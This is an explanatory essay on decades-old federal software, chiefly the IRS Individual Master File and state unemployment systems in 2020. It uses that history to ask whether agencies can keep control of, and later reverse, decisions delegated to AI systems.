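Some federal software has run for about 60 years, compared with hospitals' roughly 15 years of experience with electronic records. Officials have wanted to replace that software for decades. A technology can stay in place long after almost everyone agrees it should go, which is relevant to the assumption that institutions can take back decisions they delegate to AI.

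### The systems most in need of replacement

The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, and about 80% of it usually goes to operating and maintaining existing systems, according to GAO's *Information Technology* (2025). That leaves about $20 billion for new technology. The 80% includes the cost of running recently bought systems as well as old ones, so it doesn't measure spending on obsolete software.

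In 2019 GAO named the ten critical federal systems that most needed modernizing. By February 2025 agencies had finished three, at the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Defense (FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 ‘critical’ legacy IT systems* (2025)). Agencies expected to finish four more within a few years and two in five years or more. The last had no completion date. GAO chose these systems because they were in the worst condition, so agencies may replace ordinary software faster.

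The 2025 review scored 69 systems and named the 11 that most needed replacing. Those 11 had a median age of 41 years. Eight used outdated programming languages, seven had known security weaknesses, and four relied on unsupported hardware or software. Four had appeared on the 2019 list. Only three of the 11 had complete replacement plans, and two had no plan at all.

GAO has also struggled to get a rule requiring such plans. In 2016 it asked OMB to direct agencies to identify the systems they needed to modernize. OMB drafted guidance but never finished it, so GAO asked Congress to act. As of February 2026, GAO had seen no legislation, and agencies were still not required to plan for replacing the software.

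### The Individual Master File

The Individual Master File is the Internal Revenue Service's main record of individual taxpayers' accounts. The IRS uses it to update accounts, assess taxes and generate refunds, and nearly every other IRS system depends on its output, directly or indirectly. The trade magazine FCW (2016) says the file was first used in 1962, while GAO gives 1970. Its programmers used COBOL, an early business language, and assembly language, which is specific to one type of computer and much harder to write and maintain.

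The IRS has tried to modernize its systems since the 1970s. It named its two direct attempts to replace the master file the Customer Account Data Engine, or CADE:

| Effort | Began | Result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database network | 1970s | President Carter halted it in 1978 over privacy concerns | No figure |
| Tax Systems Modernization | 1989 | The IRS admitted in 1997 that it had wasted money on modernization | $4 billion wasted |
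| CADE 1 | Late 1990s | The IRS stopped work in 2009 | First estimate of $66 million |
| CADE 2 | 2009 | Two core programs in use since mid-2025, with more work to do | $2 billion through September 2024 |

The IRS expected CADE 1 to be ready by late 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The IRS Technology Modernization Program* (2024). The agency planned to process more than two million simple returns with it in the 2005 filing season and add more complicated ones later (IRS's *New Taxpayer Account, Processing System Debuts*). After further delays and cost overruns, the agency abandoned CADE 1 and began CADE 2. By 2021, one important CADE 2 milestone had slipped from 2014 to 2023, and development had cost about four times as much as originally planned.

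In September 2024 the IRS still expected to replace the master file by fiscal year 2028. In March 2025 it paused its modernization programs to reconsider its priorities, and it drafted nine new initiatives to replace 23 programs (GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025)). That June, Michael Faulkender, then the acting commissioner, said that "for the last 35 years, we have been five years away" from modernization, and promised to finish most of the work within two to three years (Government Executive, 2025). In January 2026, after leaving the post, he still predicted completion by 2028 (The Tax Adviser's *IRS IT overhaul set to finish by 2028, former official says*).

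The two core programs now run in Java, a modern language, and the IRS has converted parts of the process that prepares transactions for posting to accounts. But the Treasury Department's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan* still lists translating other important programs and starting work on a new store for account data as future tasks.

### Why replacement takes so long

Much of the difficulty comes from rules that exist in working form only in the code. According to a procurement notice republished by OrangeSlices AI, the two core programs had about 200,000 lines of assembly language and belong to the part of the system that contains most of the tax law. Programmers can read the tax law, but they also need to reproduce decades of decisions about how to apply it.

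The IRS required the new programs to produce the same results as the old ones. *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes the tests. Some mismatches came from mistakes in the new Java code, and others from problems with the old system's logic or data. The testers had to decide which differences to fix and which to accept.

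Few people can maintain these old systems. New IRS employees increasingly don't know the old programming languages, and many of the employees who do are eligible to retire. GAO's Kevin Walsh told Congress in 2023 that the Social Security Administration had rehired retired employees to maintain its COBOL systems (Walsh, 2023, *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems*). The shortage also slows replacement, because the programmers who keep the old system running are often the ones who can explain it to the people building the new one.

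Connections to other software add to the work of replacing an old system. By 2000 the IRS had built more than 180 additional systems to make up for the master file's limits (Route Fifty's *IRS to upgrade file system gradually* (2000)). Each was a sensible way to avoid changing the master file, but could also make it harder to remove.

Budgets also favor maintenance. The IRS reported spending $14 million to operate and maintain the master file in fiscal year 2020. By September 2024, it had spent $2 billion on CADE 2, enough for about 143 years of upkeep at the 2020 rate. The comparison is rough, since the $14 million may leave out shared computers and the cost of working around the system's limits, but it helps explain why an official with one year's budget might keep the old system.

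Some old systems are expensive to run. The Business Master File, which handles business taxes, costs $332 million a year to operate, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*. An independent estimate put the cost of modernizing it at $1.25 billion, less than four years of operating costs. But the IRS would have to find that money now, while the savings would come later and might be small. Urgent work can also take money already set aside for modernization. After the pandemic left the IRS with a backlog of paper returns, the agency suspended several projects, including two needed to replace the Individual Master File, and moved $400 million to taxpayer services.

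The last obstacle is the danger of interrupting payments. The IRS planned to switch to the new core programs in January 2025, just before the filing season. The new programs had not yet run alongside the old ones during the busiest months, and the agency would have needed to keep the old system ready in case they failed. It postponed the switch until after the season, at a cost of up to $70 million (Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024)). This was probably reasonable with hundreds of billions of dollars in refunds at stake, but similar caution every year could keep an old system running indefinitely.

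### Unemployment benefits in 2020

Old software can also limit a government's policy choices in an emergency. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, new unemployment claims rose from a little over 200,000 a week to about six million. Congress wanted to raise benefits, which states calculate and pay. Some senators wanted to cap the total at a worker's former pay, but many state systems could not quickly calculate this. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said most of them used technology at least 30 years old, and that a flat payment was the only way to get the money out fast. Congress added $600 a week to every recipient's benefits.

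Suppose a state paid $250 a week to a worker who had lost a $500-a-week job, and $500 to one who had lost a $1,500-a-week job. The extra $600 would raise the first worker's benefit to $850, or 170% of former pay, and the second's to $1,100, or 73%. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that 76% of eligible workers could receive more than they had earned. A generous flat payment may still have been good policy in a collapsing economy, but software had made the main alternative impractical.

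The limit lasted beyond the first weeks. In July 2020 Senate Republicans proposed replacing 70% of lost wages, but their plan, which never became law, would have paid a flat $200 a week until October to give states time to prepare.

Replacing old software doesn't guarantee that a government can act quickly. New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, but the historian Mar Hicks has argued that the state's newer claims website caused more trouble than the COBOL behind it. Florida's system, launched in 2013 for about $77 million, failed so badly in 2020 that the state handed out paper forms. A replacement also has to handle sudden demand and let staff change its rules.

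### What this means for AI

Old computer systems support the skeptic's claim that practical obstacles slow the handing of decisions to AI. An AI agent that settled tax disputes would need current account data and a safe way to change an account. The IRS is still building the services that would provide these, and a mistake in the master file could spread to the many systems that depend on it.

But an agency can add AI around an old system without replacing it. The IRS uses a machine learning tool to look for fraud in tax returns, and it built the tool while its master file still ran on decades-old code. Old software, like organizational habits, therefore slows full automation more than it slows AI that drafts or recommends.

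The same history is evidence against the skeptic's claim that delegation stays reversible. The IRS built extra tools to make up for the master file's weaknesses. An agency that did the same for an AI system could find the system hard to remove long after officials wanted it gone.

AI could be easier or harder to replace than old code, depending on whether its rules are written down. If a benefits system follows written instructions, staff can read them and give them to another model. If it learned from 100,000 past decisions, its standard for a deserving claim may not be recorded anywhere.

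### AI translation of old code

Cheap AI translation could weaken both lessons, by removing old systems that slow AI adoption and by making embedded software easier to replace. There is some early evidence from the IRS, which the Treasury plan reports used AI-assisted tools to improve the performance of Java code it had converted from the master file. This is a use of AI in a critical government system, but it is weaker evidence about translation because the plan does not say that AI did the conversion or report how much time the tools saved.

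The two core programs give a rough idea of how much time AI could save. The project began in April 2016, and the programs went into regular use in mid-2025, a little over nine years later. The team was already tracking defects in the new code by October 2022. If AI had written the same Java on the first day and testing had taken just as long, the project would have taken about two years and nine months. AI could also shorten testing by writing test cases and finding the causes of mismatches. It would do less to shorten waits for the filing season to end or for Congress to provide money.

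Other officials have hoped for even faster results. In March 2025 Wired reported that the Department of Government Efficiency planned to move Social Security's software off COBOL within months, probably with help from AI. The Social Security Administration had expected a similar effort in 2017 to take about five years. The Wired report describes a plan, so it is not evidence that a conversion worked.

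Faster translation would hurt the skeptic's case more than help it. It would remove some of the obstacles that slow AI adoption, and although it would make the software easier to replace, it would not help an agency replace any caseworkers it had dismissed.

Translating a program into another programming language also may not make its rules clearer. If AI converts 200,000 lines of code and officials approve the result because its outputs match those of the old program, they may understand the new program no better than the old one. They would gain more control if they also used AI to list the rules in plain English, then had tax experts check the list against the law. The IRS plans to extract more of the logic from its old programs, which could produce such a list.

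### Keeping software without losing control

People can still control what software does after decades of use. In March 2020 Congress approved payments of up to $1,200 for most adults, with smaller amounts for people on higher incomes, such as $700 for a single person earning $85,000. The IRS used the master file to help determine who was eligible, and the first payments reached bank accounts about two weeks after the law passed. Many states could not tie unemployment benefits to workers' former pay that quickly.

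The comparison is imperfect because the IRS made a single payment using tax records it already had, while states had to process new claims every week. But it shows that old software does not by itself prevent quick decisions. Besides having the data, the IRS had people who could adapt its systems.

After Congress changed the tax law in July 2025, the IRS began accepting returns under several new provisions on January 26, 2026 (IRS (2026)). The filing season was largely successful despite staff cuts, although millions of people waited a long time for refunds (Cohn (2026), in *IRS had successful filing season despite challenges*).

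Losing those staff could threaten control more than the age of the code does. Heckman (2026) reported in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* that the IRS cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and that its headcount had barely changed by October 2026 despite more than 4,000 hires. The National Taxpayers Union puts the loss among IT staff at 23%.

An agency could test its control of an AI system by changing a rule in a copy of it. A benefits office, for example, could raise an income limit and time how long staff took to make the change and confirm that decisions followed it. If that took two weeks, the office could keep the same software for 30 years and still carry out new policy. But it would have lost effective control, even of a system bought the year before, if nobody could confirm the change without asking the AI.
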